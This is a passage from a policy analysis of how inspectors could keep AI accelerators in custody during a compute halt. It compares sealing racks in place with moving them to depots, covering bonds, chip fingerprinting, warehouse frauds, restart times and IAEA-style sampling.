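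Congress made government locks and on-site supervision at distilleries optional from January 1, 1980, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code*. But officers may still enter a distillery by day or night, use force if the owner refuses, and break up walls or floors to search for hidden pipes. A chip inspectorate would want similar rights, to look for a second exit or an undeclared power cable.

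On December 1, 1982, customs warehouses also switched from resident officers to audits and spot checks. The U.S. Customs Service gave its reasons in Federal Register (1982). Resident officers cost the economy $10 million a year and filled 509 posts, whereas audits and spot checks would cost about $1 million in their first year, spread over 1,538 warehouses. Customs had tried the new system in Baltimore and Philadelphia and found that warehouse keepers could take over the record-keeping at little or no extra cost. In a circular, ATF, which then regulated alcohol, told companies to cross out "Customs Officer in Charge" on their forms and write "Proprietor".

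Some keepers objected that an officer's presence deterred crime. Customs replied that officers were unarmed, did not patrol and mostly did paperwork, and that many came for only an hour or two a day. It also argued that an officer who had known the staff for years was more likely to collude with them than a team arriving unannounced. One keeper supported the change because staff had waited hours at night for an officer to arrive with the keys.

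The argument about collusion also applies to accelerators, and it favors rotating teams of inspectors over a permanent team. The argument about cost is weaker for accelerators. Customs could accept a delay in finding a shortage because the keeper would still owe the duty, with interest. By the time a late audit of a chip depot found accelerators missing, they might already have been used to train a model. An inspectorate should therefore probably combine the two systems, keeping its own lock on the door and making surprise visits. A spare key in a sealed box would let the keeper in during a fire, and the broken seal would show that someone had used it.

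### How large the bond would have to be

The bond is a contract between three parties. TTB's *Proposed Revision of Distilled Spirits Plant Regulations* (2008) describes the version for distilleries, which covers the tax due on stored spirits. If the taxpayer fails to pay, a surety (an insurance or bonding company) pays the government, up to the bond's limit. This suits a tax debt because the payment replaces the money the government lost, but if 10,000 accelerators went missing, a payment would not stop them from being used.

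For accelerators, the bond would have to work mainly as a deterrent. If the owner cares only about money and keeps the gain even when caught, the condition is

p × B > G

where p is the chance that the inspectorate detects the breach, B is the size of the bond and G is the owner's gain.

For the example site, assume that the bond covers a duty of 5 percent on $3.1 billion of accelerators, which is $155 million. If the chips last four years, a year's use must be worth at least about $775 million to the owner, or buying them would not have made sense. With a nine-in-ten chance of detection, the owner would expect to lose $140 million and gain $775 million. Even certain detection would not deter this owner. (If the chips were free of duty, a bond based on duty would cover nothing.)

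If detection also stops the breach before the owner gains anything, the owner profits only when the inspectorate misses the breach, so the condition becomes p × B > (1 − p) × G. The table shows the smallest bond that would deter the owner in each case.

| Chance of detection | Bond needed if the owner keeps a year's gain | Bond needed if detection prevents the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,550 million | $775 million |
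| 90% | $861 million | $86 million |
| 99% | $783 million | $8 million |

At 90 percent, the $155 million bond fails in the middle column but succeeds in the last. The middle column fits a sealed data center better, while the last fits a depot better because the authorities would have a chance to recover the chips before the owner could reinstall them.

Both the owner and the keeper also have to be liable under bond. The American rules make both the importer and the keeper liable under their bonds. If only the keeper were liable, an owner who stood to gain enough could pay the keeper more than the keeper expected to lose.

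A bond of $775 million may be much too low, because it reflects what the chips are worth when everybody else has chips too. During a halt, a company that secretly trained a model would have something its competitors could not make. A government that wanted the computing for military reasons might not be deterred by any sum. A bond is still worth having, because it gives the keeper and the surety a reason to take care, but a custody system shouldn't depend on it to stop a determined owner.

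### Taking accelerators in

As with in-place sealing, intake should begin with attestation in the data center, while the machines are still running. Each accelerator would then run a short standard job that a dummy could not do. The result would also give the owner evidence that the unit worked before the keeper took it. Inspectors would then read the serial number on each tray and link it to the accelerators inside.

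The owner's data needs protection before any hardware leaves the building. Compute trays usually have their own solid-state drives, which may hold model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model. The simplest protection is for the owner to remove and keep the drives. They do not need to be in custody, because its purpose is to stop computing and the drives cannot compute. Inspectors should watch the removal so that nobody takes or changes anything else. If each tray had five drives (an assumed figure), the example site would have about 125,000 to remove.

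Encryption would avoid most of that work, as long as the key does not travel with the drive. Servers can store the key in a security chip on their circuit board, so the owner would have to keep a copy elsewhere and delete the one on the chip. The accelerators' working memory is less of a worry because it loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

The register is sensitive too, because it shows how much computing each company has. American customs rules already forbid warehouse keepers from disclosing the business information in their files, and the government can close a warehouse that breaks this rule.

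Liquid-cooled trays need to be drained and dried before packing, because water left inside could freeze in transit or corrode the metal over two years. Technicians would then cap the hose fittings, put each tray in an antistatic bag with a drying agent, and pack it in a padded crate with a device that records shocks. The customs rules require only safe, sanitary storage that minimizes damage, but a chip depot would also need dry air and a steady temperature. The customs rule puts the expense and risk on the owner, who would have to pay for the packing, the storage, and any chips that fail. This is fair when an importer chooses to delay paying duty, but much harder to defend when a government has ordered the storage.

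An inspector would seal each crate and enter its seal number in the register. At the depot, the keeper, the carrier and another inspector would check the seals, weigh the crates and sign for them together. They should agree on the count before the truck leaves, because the fifteen days customs allows for reporting a discrepancy would be far too long.

A crate of scrap can match the expected weight, so inspectors should also open some crates at random and switch on the trays inside. That requires a test bench with power and cooling, which the depot should not have anywhere else. The bench should have room for only a few trays, with a meter on its power supply and the inspectorate's lock on its switch.

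### Telling one accelerator from another

A cheat can copy a serial number onto another chip. Attestation is harder to fake, but someone with the chip in a laboratory might be able to extract its secret key. Researchers have therefore tried to identify accelerators by their small manufacturing differences, much as the IAEA identifies its metal seals by their scratches.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) identifies a chip by making its processing units race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip. A number called a seed sets the delays in the race, and a new seed produces a new fingerprint, so a cheat cannot simply replay an old answer. Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200s with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for a total of 480 runs at about three seconds each. They used eight of each set of ten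 runs as the reference and tried to match the other two to the right chip. Single runs matched correctly 98.8 percent of the time, and using the better match from a pair of runs raised the accuracy to 100 percent.

The test was so small that the 95 percent confidence interval for the paired runs extends down to 98.5 percent accuracy. At that rate, inspectors would misidentify 1,500 of the example site's 100,000 accelerators, and picking the right chip out of 100,000 should be harder than picking it out of 24. Inspectors at a depot have an easier task, because they only need to check whether a chip matches the fingerprint filed under its serial number. The important figure for that check is how often a wrong chip would pass, which the accuracy rates do not measure.

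The bigger gap is that Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive transport, power cycling and changes in temperature, all of which stored accelerators would go through. If a chip failed to match its fingerprint after two years, inspectors could not tell whether someone had swapped it or storage had altered its timing. An inspectorate could test this fairly cheaply before any halt by fingerprinting a few hundred accelerators, packing them, driving them around, storing them for some months and fingerprinting them again.

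Other timing tests are better at identifying the model than the individual chip. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each part of a chip takes to reach different areas of memory. They tested five rented GPUs and told two of them apart with 100 percent accuracy, but those two were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, so the result does not show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. The RTX 5090's pattern hardly changed during six hours at full load, which is encouraging for custody.

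Their method would still be useful at intake, where an owner might hand over old chips labeled as new ones. Nvidia's B200 consists of two pieces of silicon joined in one package, and Alpay and Alpay detected the join because reaching memory on the far side took 30 clock cycles longer. The much older V100 showed no such division. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) instead distinguishes chips by tiny rounding differences in their arithmetic, which vary between models but not between two chips of the same model.

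All of these tests need a working chip with the power on. Inspectors could take fingerprints before the shutdown, on the test bench and at release. For the rest of the halt, they would have to rely on the crate, its seal and the register.

### Warehouse frauds

Commodity lenders and traders also rely on warehouse records to know what is being stored, and several well-known frauds have exploited this. None involved computer chips, but the methods would transfer easily to them.

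In 1963, lenders discovered that storage tanks in Bayonne, New Jersey, contained far less soybean oil than the warehouse receipts showed. The tanks were on the premises of Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, a company run by Anthony De Angelis. An American Express subsidiary was the official custodian under an arrangement called field warehousing, in which the custodian takes charge of goods on the owner's site instead of moving them. Many of the subsidiary's local staff had worked for Allied. Some tanks were mostly water with a layer of oil on top, which satisfied inspectors who took samples from the hatch. Allied also pumped oil between tanks so that inspectors counted it more than once. The losses exceeded $150 million.

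A company with a spare hall might offer it as a depot, which would greatly reduce trucking. The Bayonne case is a good reason to refuse, or at least to insist on guards and technicians who have never worked for the owner. Otherwise the depot has the weaknesses of in-place storage without the cameras and meters that make sealing credible. Inspectors should also choose which crates to open, including those at the bottom of a stack, and stop all movement in the building until they finish counting.

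In a fraud at the Chinese port of Qingdao that came to light in 2014, the metals trader Dezheng Resources used duplicate warehouse receipts to pledge the same metal to several lenders. Each lender had a document, but there was not enough metal to cover all their claims.

Accelerators could attract the same kind of fraud, since lenders already accept them as security. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023. A halt would cut the income that repays such loans, and lenders might then try to claim the chips from the depot. Two data centers could also each count the same batch of accelerators toward their obligation to shut down. If every depot used a single register that listed each serial number once, this double counting would be prevented. The register should also record lenders' claims, and the depot's receipts should not be transferable,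 so that nobody can collect a chip merely by holding a receipt.

In March 2023, the London Metal Exchange found that bags in a Rotterdam warehouse contained stones instead of nickel. It canceled nine warrants covering 54 tonnes. Warrants are documents that give traders ownership of metal in the exchange's approved warehouses, and traders can buy and sell them without seeing the metal. The problem emerged only when nickel was leaving the warehouse. The exchange then had other warehouses check their bagged nickel, which they could do by weighing the bags.

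Seals would not have helped if the stones were in the bags from the start, so the tests at intake matter a great deal. The stones replaced about 0.14 percent of the nickel in the exchange's warehouses. The same share of the example site would be 140 accelerators, or about two racks. An owner who sent in that many dummies and kept the real chips running elsewhere could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three months without breaking any of the depot's seals.

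## How long each arrangement takes to set up and to undo

The form of custody affects how long the inspectorate needs to get every accelerator under control, and it matters even more when the halt ends and the owners want their machines back. It does not affect how soon the accelerators stop computing, because technicians would switch them off in their racks under either arrangement.

### One rack on each route

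When a rack is sealed in place, the cables that join it to neighboring racks stay plugged in. After the halt ends, inspectors remove the seals, and technicians check for leaks and corrosion, restore the power and run tests.

It would be prudent to drain liquid-cooled racks before sealing them for a two-year halt. *Liquid Cooling Integration and Logistics White Paper*, by Gonzalez, Wächter and colleagues for an industry group called the Open Compute Project, cautions that coolant can deteriorate over years of storage. NVIDIA warns in the manual for its liquid-cooled switches that long storage full of coolant can damage internal connections, and it allows at most 45 days before a switch sent for repair reaches its laboratory. That limit applies to a switch detached from its rack, so it may be too strict for a rack still connected to the building's pipes, but a two-year halt is 16 times as long.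 The white paper recommends filling empty cooling parts with an inert gas such as nitrogen, which prevents corrosion and biological growth, and checking the pressure from time to time. Inspectors would want the pressure gauge outside the sealed door.

Draining and refilling therefore probably belong to both routes. Removal adds the uncabling, the packing, two truck journeys, the storage and the recabling.

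A depot could take either the compute trays alone or whole racks. Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, which gives instructions for returning a faulty tray, describes the handling each tray needs. A trained technician slides the tray onto a lift, covers its connectors, blows out the coolant with compressed air for about five minutes, fills the tray with nitrogen, tags it with the date and pressure, and packs it. A pallet holds four trays. The example site's 25,000 trays would need 100,000 connector covers, 50,000 hose caps and 6,250 pallets, or about 240 truckloads, assuming 26 pallets per truck.

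Removing whole racks would be quicker, because a crew drains each rack once instead of 18 times and leaves its internal wiring alone. If each truck carried a dozen racks, emptying the site would take 116 truckloads. Gonzalez and colleagues treat shipping complete racks as an ordinary option, and the calculations below assume that racks are shipped whole.

Under their guidance, technicians check a returned rack for transport damage and leave it in a side room until it matches the data hall's temperature and humidity. They then test the wiring, pressure-test the cooling loop with gas, rinse it, fill it and let the air out, because trapped air can make servers fail. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend refilling and trial-running the rack in a separate room, so that a leak does not damage working machines. If each rack spent a day there, a site taking back 70 racks a day would need room for 70.

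The crew then moves the rack into position and reconnects it. NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* covers every tray and power shelf in the rack and the networks that connect racks. Racks sealed in place would need similar checks, but technicians should find far fewer loose or swapped cables.

### How long the example site would take to restart

The time from a request for release to a working cluster is roughly

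restart time = authorization + (racks ÷ racks handled per day) + testing

Nobody has yet returned a large AI cluster from storage, so the rates for the middle term have to come from new installations.

The fastest to be set up was xAI's Colossus in Memphis in 2024, which had as many accelerators as the example site. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* repeats a statement by NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, that the initial 100,000 took 19 days to set up. Lockwood says more carefully that 19 days passed between the first rack's arrival and the start of training. According to Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster*, each rack held 64 accelerators, which gives a rate of about 82 racks a day, or 73 if each rack had held 72. These rates are upper limits, because some racks may have arrived after training began.

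Work at a CoreWeave site in Denton, Texas, went more slowly. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) describes internal messages in which executives blamed the delay on partners' setbacks, among other things. Only "a few racks" had arrived as of November 2025, but crews had installed more than 16,000 accelerators by the end of December. On one day they brought over 2,000 online, equal to 28 racks of 72. The average was between four and seven racks a day, depending on when in November the count began.

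OpenAI's cluster in Abilene, Texas, received its first deliveries in June 2025 and had 824 megawatts of computing equipment in July 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. If each rack drew as much power as a GB300 rack, that would be about 6,000 racks in 13 months, or 15 a day. Builders were still finishing the later buildings during that time, so the crews could probably have installed racks faster.

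The table assumes that removed racks return to service at 15 or 70 a day. Denton's average would be too pessimistic for most restarts, because its crews were waiting for others. The rates for sealed racks, 100 and 500 a day, are assumptions. If a two-person team needs an hour to unseal, inspect and reconnect a rack, it can finish eight in a working day, so these rates would require about 13 and 63 teams. Refilling drained racks would require more people. The table allows 14 days for authorization in every case, because a decision to end the halt need not depend on where the chips are. That figure is the notice period for moving chips in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

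| Days for the example site | Sealed, fast | Sealed, slow | Removed, fast | Removed, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Handling 1,389 racks | 3 | 14 | 20 | 93 |
| Testing | 2 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Total | 19 | 35 | 41 | 128 |

The testing times are also assumptions, with some support from a much smaller installation. Principled Technologies' *Accelerate AI time to value with Dell Services* (2026) reports a timed comparison that promotes Dell's installation service. Engineers installing an AI cluster for the first time took 53 hours to set up two eight-accelerator servers and their supporting equipment. A Dell technician, starting with a rack that the factory had already built and tested, needed eight. Checking and fixing faults took between a fifth and a quarter of the total in both cases, which is close to the share of handling and testing time in the removal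 columns. (The fast removal column may count some testing twice, because Colossus's 19 days ended with a cluster that was already training.)

The comparison is an advertisement, but the breakdown of the hours is useful. The newcomers spent only three of their 53 hours on racking and cabling, and most of the rest on planning, software and mistakes such as writing an installer to a USB stick in the wrong format. An owner who removes racks should therefore keep the network addresses, cable maps and software settings as carefully as the hardware, and stay in touch with the people who built the cluster.

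Removal adds 22 days in the fast case and 93 in the slow one. If a year's use of the site is worth $775 million, as assumed in the bond calculation, those delays would cost the owner up to about $47 million and $197 million. The actual loss would be smaller, since some racks could be running while others were still on trucks.

Sealing in place is also faster to set up than removal, by a similar margin. Inspectors could seal the doors of all ten halls on the first day and the racks over the next 3 to 14 days, working at the same rates as for unsealing. Emptying the site would take 20 to 93 days if crews removed racks as fast as they install them, though removal might be faster because outgoing racks don't need testing. Either way, hundreds of racks would wait in the halls for weeks before a truck took them, so a halt that relies on depots also has to begin with sealing racks in place.

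### When many sites need the same crews

All these figures assume that the example site does not have to compete for crews. At the end of an international halt, every owner would want the same electricians, cooling technicians and network engineers in the same month.

NVIDIA's output gives a rough idea of how many crews there are, because customers cannot keep installing racks faster than the company ships them. On its *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), NVIDIA said it was producing about 1,000 racks a week, or 143 a day for the whole world, and expected production to rise. Tunguz (2025) quotes an earlier statement that the major cloud companies were *each* deploying nearly 1,000 a week on average, which is hard to reconcile with total production of 1,000 three months later. The lower figure is safer for planning, although the number of crews has probably grown since.

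For a site in a queue, the restart formula becomes

restart time = authorization + (racks ahead in the queue + own racks) ÷ R + testing

where R is the number of racks a day that all the crews together can handle. Suppose ten sites like the example site have sent their racks to depots, and R is 143. The 13,890 racks take 97 days. If the crews share their time equally, all ten sites wait about that long for their last racks. If the crews complete two sites at a time, the first pair is ready for testing after 19 days and the last pair still after 97, but the average falls to 58. Serving sites in turn is therefore better overall, but it gives some companies an 11-week lead over their competitors. Owners would fight over the order, so the inspectorate should settle it, perhaps by lot, before the racks leave.

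Removal takes longer to undo after a very large halt. If the idle stock equals two years of production, crews who install accelerators as fast as factories make them need two years to put them all back.

Crew capacity also limits how quickly removal can be set up. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to bring their clusters into declared facilities. At 143 racks a day, crews could move about 17,000 racks in that time, fewer than three sites the size of Abilene hold. Their draft avoids most of the problem by letting large data centers stay where they are. Sending every idle accelerator to a depot by the deadline would require many more crews.

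Trucks are the least likely to run short, because even at 70 racks a day a site would need only about six truckloads. Specialized parts are a greater worry, because a halt might stop production of new racks, and suppliers of hoses, seals and connectors might close their lines or switch to other products. Skills also fade, and Principled Technologies points out that administrators who rarely do large installations need extra time to relearn the work. The inspectorate could require owners to buy spare parts before the shutdown and to practice restarting a few racks occasionally, without connecting them to one another.

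Sites that seal their accelerators in place would also compete for staff, but they would need them for hours per rack instead of days and would mostly use their own technicians. They would need almost no trucks or packing materials.

### Who pays, and who can release the machines

The 14-day authorization term in the table is only a number someone chose in a draft. Courts and governments have taken far longer to decide what to do with impounded computers.

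In January 2012, American prosecutors charged the operators of Megaupload, a file-sharing service, with copyright crimes. Megaupload had leased 1,103 servers from Carpathia Hosting. According to Carpathia's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012), the government seized the servers in Ashburn, Virginia, but left them in the building and copied only selected data. Eight days later, the prosecutors MacBride and Prabhu (2012) wrote that the United States did not have custody or control of the servers, and that the hosting companies might soon begin deleting their contents.

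Almost everyone else objected to deleting the data. Megaupload wanted it for its defense, the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted lawful users to get their files back, and the film studios' association wanted evidence for lawsuits. Megaupload offered to take the servers, but the government and the studios opposed that. None of the other parties would take them, so Carpathia kept them and paid more than $9,000 a day to leave them powered and connected. By the time it went to court in March, it had spent nearly half a million dollars keeping hardware with a book value of $1.25 million.

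Carpathia then had to move them anyway, because its contracts for the space had ended. It put the cost of transport at $65,000 and of its own climate-controlled data center at over $37,000 a month. At those prices the move would pay for itself in about eight days. These figures aren't a fair comparison of sealing with removal, since sealed accelerators would have no power or network service to pay for, but the case does show that in-place custody depends on the operator keeping the building. If a halt cut off a cloud company's income, the company could lose its lease, and the racks would have to move at short notice without a plan.

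SiliconANGLE's *Carpathia Seeks Government Help In Retaining Sized Megaupload Files* (2012) reported that at the hearing in April, a prosecutor argued that taxpayers should not pay to keep the files. The judge told the parties to negotiate. Three years later they still had no agreement, according to QTS's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Renewed Motion for Protective Order* (2015). QTS had bought Carpathia and was paying about $5,760 a month to store servers that nobody had used in any litigation. Slashdot's *Five Years Later, Legal Megaupload Data Is Still Trapped On Dead Servers* reported that the servers were still in storage in 2017.

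Storing accelerators would be cheap. QTS paid about $5 a month for each server. At the same price per tray, the example site would pay $130,000 a month, or about $3 million over two years, which is 0.1 percent of what the accelerators cost. Guards, dry air and inspections would multiply that several times, but the total would still be small next to the price of the accelerators. In the Megaupload case, the argument over who should pay took years. Governments could avoid that argument by naming the payer in the law that orders the halt.

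Iran impounded far more machines. It has licensed cryptocurrency mining since 2019, but many miners ran unlicensed farms on subsidized electricity. The main power utility, Tavanir, closed more than 7,200 such farms and seized over 250,000 machines, according to Financial Tribune's *Seized Cryptomining Equipment Released*. The prosecutor-general's office banned the release of the equipment until parliament passed a law on illegal mining, but the courts later overrode the state's hold on at least some of it. In January 2023, the agency that collects and sells state property still held about 150,000 machines, and said it had returned some and would release many more under those rulings (Gkritsi, 2023).

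A mining machine is a simple device that works alone, so its return from storage is a poor guide to how a cluster would fare. The legal history is more relevant, because the state seized the machines first and left the terms of release to a later law, and owners went to court. If this happened during a halt, a court might release accelerators while the halt was still in force, or the lack of a release law might keep them in storage after it ended. The agency's head also asked Tavanir to propose uses for the remaining machines that would not harm the grid. An inspectorate should expect similar proposals for using stored accelerators.

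### An empty hall and a damaged rack

The main gain from removal is that the owner gets back the hall, which it might use for ordinary computing or rent out. Both arrangements free the electricity, but sealing leaves the floor space, cooling plant and power equipment idle. ENR, a construction magazine, reports that a hall at Abilene for up to 25 megawatts of equipment takes roughly ten months from start to energizing. The example site's halls are slightly smaller, so emptying one would give its owner space that takes most of a year to build.

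On Christmas Eve 2022, Elon Musk ordered Twitter to disconnect its Sacramento data center, one of the company's three (Woo and Holmes, *Musk's Server Cuts at Twitter Could Inspire Other CEOs*). Twitter eventually moved and reconfigured 5,200 racks and 148,000 servers, freed 48 megawatts, and claimed savings of $100 million a year (Data Center Dynamics, *X/Twitter claims $100m in annual savings after exiting Sacramento data center*). Tesla, another of Musk's companies, signed a lease on the building in June 2023.

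Within days of the disconnection, Twitter had an outage of several hours that affected more than 10,000 American users. SiliconANGLE (2022), citing The New York Times, reported that three people familiar with Twitter's systems thought Sacramento could have made it less severe by serving as a backup. They did not claim that the removal caused the outage, and the loss of spare capacity they described would also follow from sealing the building. The main lesson is that operators need time before a shutdown, under either arrangement, to find out which other services depend on the site.

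Twitter's racks averaged about 9 kilowatts, less than a tenth of what a GB300 rack draws, so they were probably much easier to move than liquid-cooled racks. As the new lease suggests, another tenant may occupy the hall when the halt ends, leaving the racks with nowhere to go. Waiting ten months for a new hall would lengthen the restart from 128 days to more than a year. Owners could let halls only for short terms so that the racks could return, but tenants would pay less.

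The owner has to weigh the value of the hall against the damage that moving the hardware can cause. Gonzalez and colleagues tell technicians to look for bent frames, loose electrical connectors, damaged hoses and leaking couplings on delivery. NVIDIA also limits the temperature at which its switches can be shipped, to between −40 and 70 degrees Celsius when they are drained, but only 5 to 60 degrees when they are full of liquid.

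The breakage rate for racks moved twice is a guess. If one tray in a hundred failed, the example site would lose 250 trays, which hold 1,000 accelerators worth $31 million at the H100's price. At one in a thousand, it would lose $3 million. Even the higher loss is less than the $47 million that the extra delay would cost in the fast case. Damage would matter more if spare parts were scarce, because a missing hose worth a few dollars could keep a $2 million rack idle.

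Machines can also fail without anyone moving them. Cogent, another of Megaupload's hosts, had copied its share of the data onto sixteen hard drives, and eight did not work when it tried to read them in 2016. Complete Music Update attributes the failures to lack of use, and TorrentFreak's *Megaupload Hard Drives Are Unreadable, Hosting Company Warns* adds that the data might still have been recoverable. Accelerators, unlike hard drives, have no moving parts, so this failure rate does not apply to them, but neither a sealed hall nor a depot would protect them from aging.

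Maintaining hardware in storage can also conflict with keeping it sealed. Gonzalez and colleagues want periodic pressure checks on gas-filled cooling parts, and a refill when the pressure drops. When trays are reinstalled, Lenovo's *Install compute tray* tells technicians to check each tray's tag for its nitrogen pressure and filling date. If the valve is inside a sealed crate, technicians have to break the seal to reach it. Designers could avoid this by putting a gauge and a filling valve through the crate wall. Whole racks are again easier to manage, because they have 1,389 cooling loops to check instead of 25,000.

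Removal always means unplugging, labeling and later reconnecting every link between racks. Fiber-optic cables break inside if a technician bends them too sharply, and the fault may show up only in testing. If a two-person crew needs three hours per rack (an assumed figure), recabling the example site takes more than 8,000 working hours. Leaving the cables in the hall, with their ends capped and labeled, would save laying them again, but only if nobody else wants the hall.

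### Honest owners and cheats

Each day of delay costs an honest owner about $2 million at the example site. A slow restart also makes a halt harder to agree to. Governments worried that a halt might be a mistake would hesitate less if reversing it took three weeks rather than four months, and a company facing four months would lobby harder against joining.

An owner who breaks the halt needs no authorization, can skip most of the testing and does not have to restart the whole site. Restarting a sealed hall could take only hours, or a little longer if the owner first has to refill drained racks. If the owner takes the racks back from a depot, installing 139 of them at 15 to 70 a day would take two to nine days. The 10,000 accelerators in those racks could then reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day, long before crews had finished the other nine halls.

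Unequal restart times could also cause trouble between governments. If one country sealed its accelerators in place while its rival sent them to depots, and the agreement later collapsed, the first country could be computing at full scale weeks before the second. Both would know this when they signed, so the rival would have good reason to insist on the same form of custody for both.

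## How much inspection each arrangement needs

Moving the racks to depots leaves an inspectorate with fewer places to watch, but inspectors first have to observe every rack leaving one building and arriving at another. Whether this extra work is worthwhile depends on how long the halt lasts and how closely inspectors would have to watch the racks if they were left in place.

### What the nuclear inspectors manage in a year

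In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Those totals don't include working days, which matter most for planning, so the averages here use 2023 figures. That year the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications. It had 1,367 sites to cover, 848 safeguards staff and a regular safeguards budget of €162 million.

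That works out at about ten field days per site per year and €11,300 per field day. On an average day, about 39 people were in the field. The daily cost includes laboratories, satellite images and office staff, so a day of chip inspection might be cheaper.

A closely watched country needs much more inspection than the average. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the IAEA had to monitor 18 nuclear facilities and nine other locations there much more intensively. IAEA Bulletin's *Iran and the IAEA* (2016) put the additional cost at €9.2 million a year. The staff working on Iran had more than doubled since before 2014, and the number of images and measurements arriving each day from remote equipment had almost doubled. Since both grew, it would be unwise to assume that cameras will replace inspectors in a demanding regime.

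A chip inspectorate could not expect to borrow many of these people. The IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024) set verification funding at €171.4 million, 39 percent of the operating budget, and *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) keeps it there for two more years. Di Sario's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (2026) reports that staff regularly point out that inflation is eroding their funding. According to the IAEA, its head of safeguards expects the workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power.

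Checking every rack seal once at ten data centers like the example site would take about 27,800 checks, more than the IAEA made in all of 2025.

### How many racks to open

Inspectors do not have to open every rack to find out whether somebody has emptied some of them. If they open *n* racks at random out of *N*, any one emptied rack has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the sample. If there are *d* emptied racks, the chance that all of them escape is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*) multiplied by itself *d* times. Call the chance of missing the loss that the inspectorate will accept β. Solving for *n* gives

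n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

The IAEA uses an approximate rule of this kind for nuclear material. Here *N* is the number of items in a store, and *d* is the number a cheat would have to tamper with to collect a significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the agency's formula requires at most three more checks than an exact calculation in all cases relevant to safeguards, so the approximation is good enough.

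The table gives the rule's results for the example site's 1,389 racks, with β = 0.05, rounded up. The last column assumes that a two-person team can open, count and reseal eight racks a day, or four per inspector-day (one inspector working for one day). As before, the times are calculated by counting each accelerator as one H100.

| Racks emptied | Time for those accelerators to reach 10²⁴ operations | Racks to open for a 95% chance of finding the loss | Inspector-days |
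|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | about 28 hours | 30 | 8 |
| 14 | about 12 days | 268 | 67 |
| 1 | about 5 months | 1,320 | 330 |

Inspectors can detect a large loss by opening a few racks, but to find a single empty rack they have to open nearly all of them. An inspectorate therefore has to decide how small a loss it needs to catch. Accelerators have no equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards, but the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is a reasonable starting point. One missing rack would be slow to reach that limit, but it could do so four times during a two-year halt.

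Inspectors can open far fewer racks per visit if they accept a lower chance of detection each time. To have an even chance of finding at least one of 14 empty racks, they need to open only 68. If they draw a new random sample every month and the racks stay empty, the chance of having missed the loss falls to 3 percent after five visits. They would open 340 racks in total, somewhat more than the 268 needed for a 95 percent chance on the first visit. Because detection could take months, this approach would suit slow pilfering better than a planned breach.

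The rule assumes that inspectors notice any loss in the racks they check. A cheat who wants about 1,000 accelerators could empty 14 racks or take one tray from each of 252 racks. A small sample could easily miss the 14 empty racks, though an inspector who checked one would see the loss immediately. A single missing tray is easy to overlook, but with 252 racks affected, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding a missing tray if they opened only 17 racks and counted all the trays in each.

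It therefore makes sense to mix quick and careful checks. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan* covers the nuclear equivalent, sampling by multiple methods. If inspectors can see into the racks without opening them, they could glance into 268 racks and count the trays in 17. At five minutes a glance, a two-person team could finish in about five days, while opening all 268 would take more than 33.

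Neither check would reveal dummy trays. If convincing dummies replaced the 252 stolen trays, inspectors would need to power on and test about 296 of the site's 25,000 trays, chosen at random. That is a lot of testing for a routine visit, which is a good reason to test thoroughly before the seals go on.

### What an intact hall seal saves

All these figures treat every rack as equally doubtful. If inspectors have already counted the racks in a hall and the seals on its six openings are intact, they have good reason to believe the count is still correct. They then need to open only a few racks on each visit, in case somebody has defeated the seals without leaving a trace.

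When a hall seal fails, only that hall's 139 racks are in doubt, so inspectors apply the rule with *N* = 139. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty rack, they need to open 27 racks if 14 are empty and 133 if only one is. At an unsealed site, they would need to open 268 and 1,320 racks, respectively. Recounting the entire hall takes about 35 inspector-days, and rack seals would save most of that time.

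At the failure rate assumed earlier, one seal in a thousand per year, ten sites with a total of 600 hall seals would have a false alarm about every 20 months. People entering the halls would create much more work for inspectors. If leaks and repairs interrupted the record in one hall in ten every month, and the racks had no seals of their own, recounting at the ten sites would take almost 350 inspector-days a month.

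### What cameras save, and the review they require

A camera or electronic seal that reports over a network saves inspectors from visiting a site just to collect its data. Remote reporting also quickly reveals when the equipment is starting to fail, as the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) points out. The IAEA says it monitored 142 facilities remotely in 2020 and 165 in 2023.

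Someone has to review the pictures the cameras take. Suppose the example site has 50 cameras, each taking a picture every second because someone could carry off a tray quickly. They would produce 4.3 million pictures a day, and a reviewer who spent one second on each would need 150 eight-hour days to review them.

Software has to do most of the image review. The IAEA has been developing image analysis based on deep learning. By mid-2025 it had authorized this software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, and it reports a substantial reduction in the time inspectors spend on review. Images of an idle data hall should be easier to analyze than those of a working nuclear plant. If the software flagged one image in 100,000, a reviewer would have 43 a day to examine from the example site. Reviewers should also check some unflagged images, since an owner might learn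 what the software ignores.

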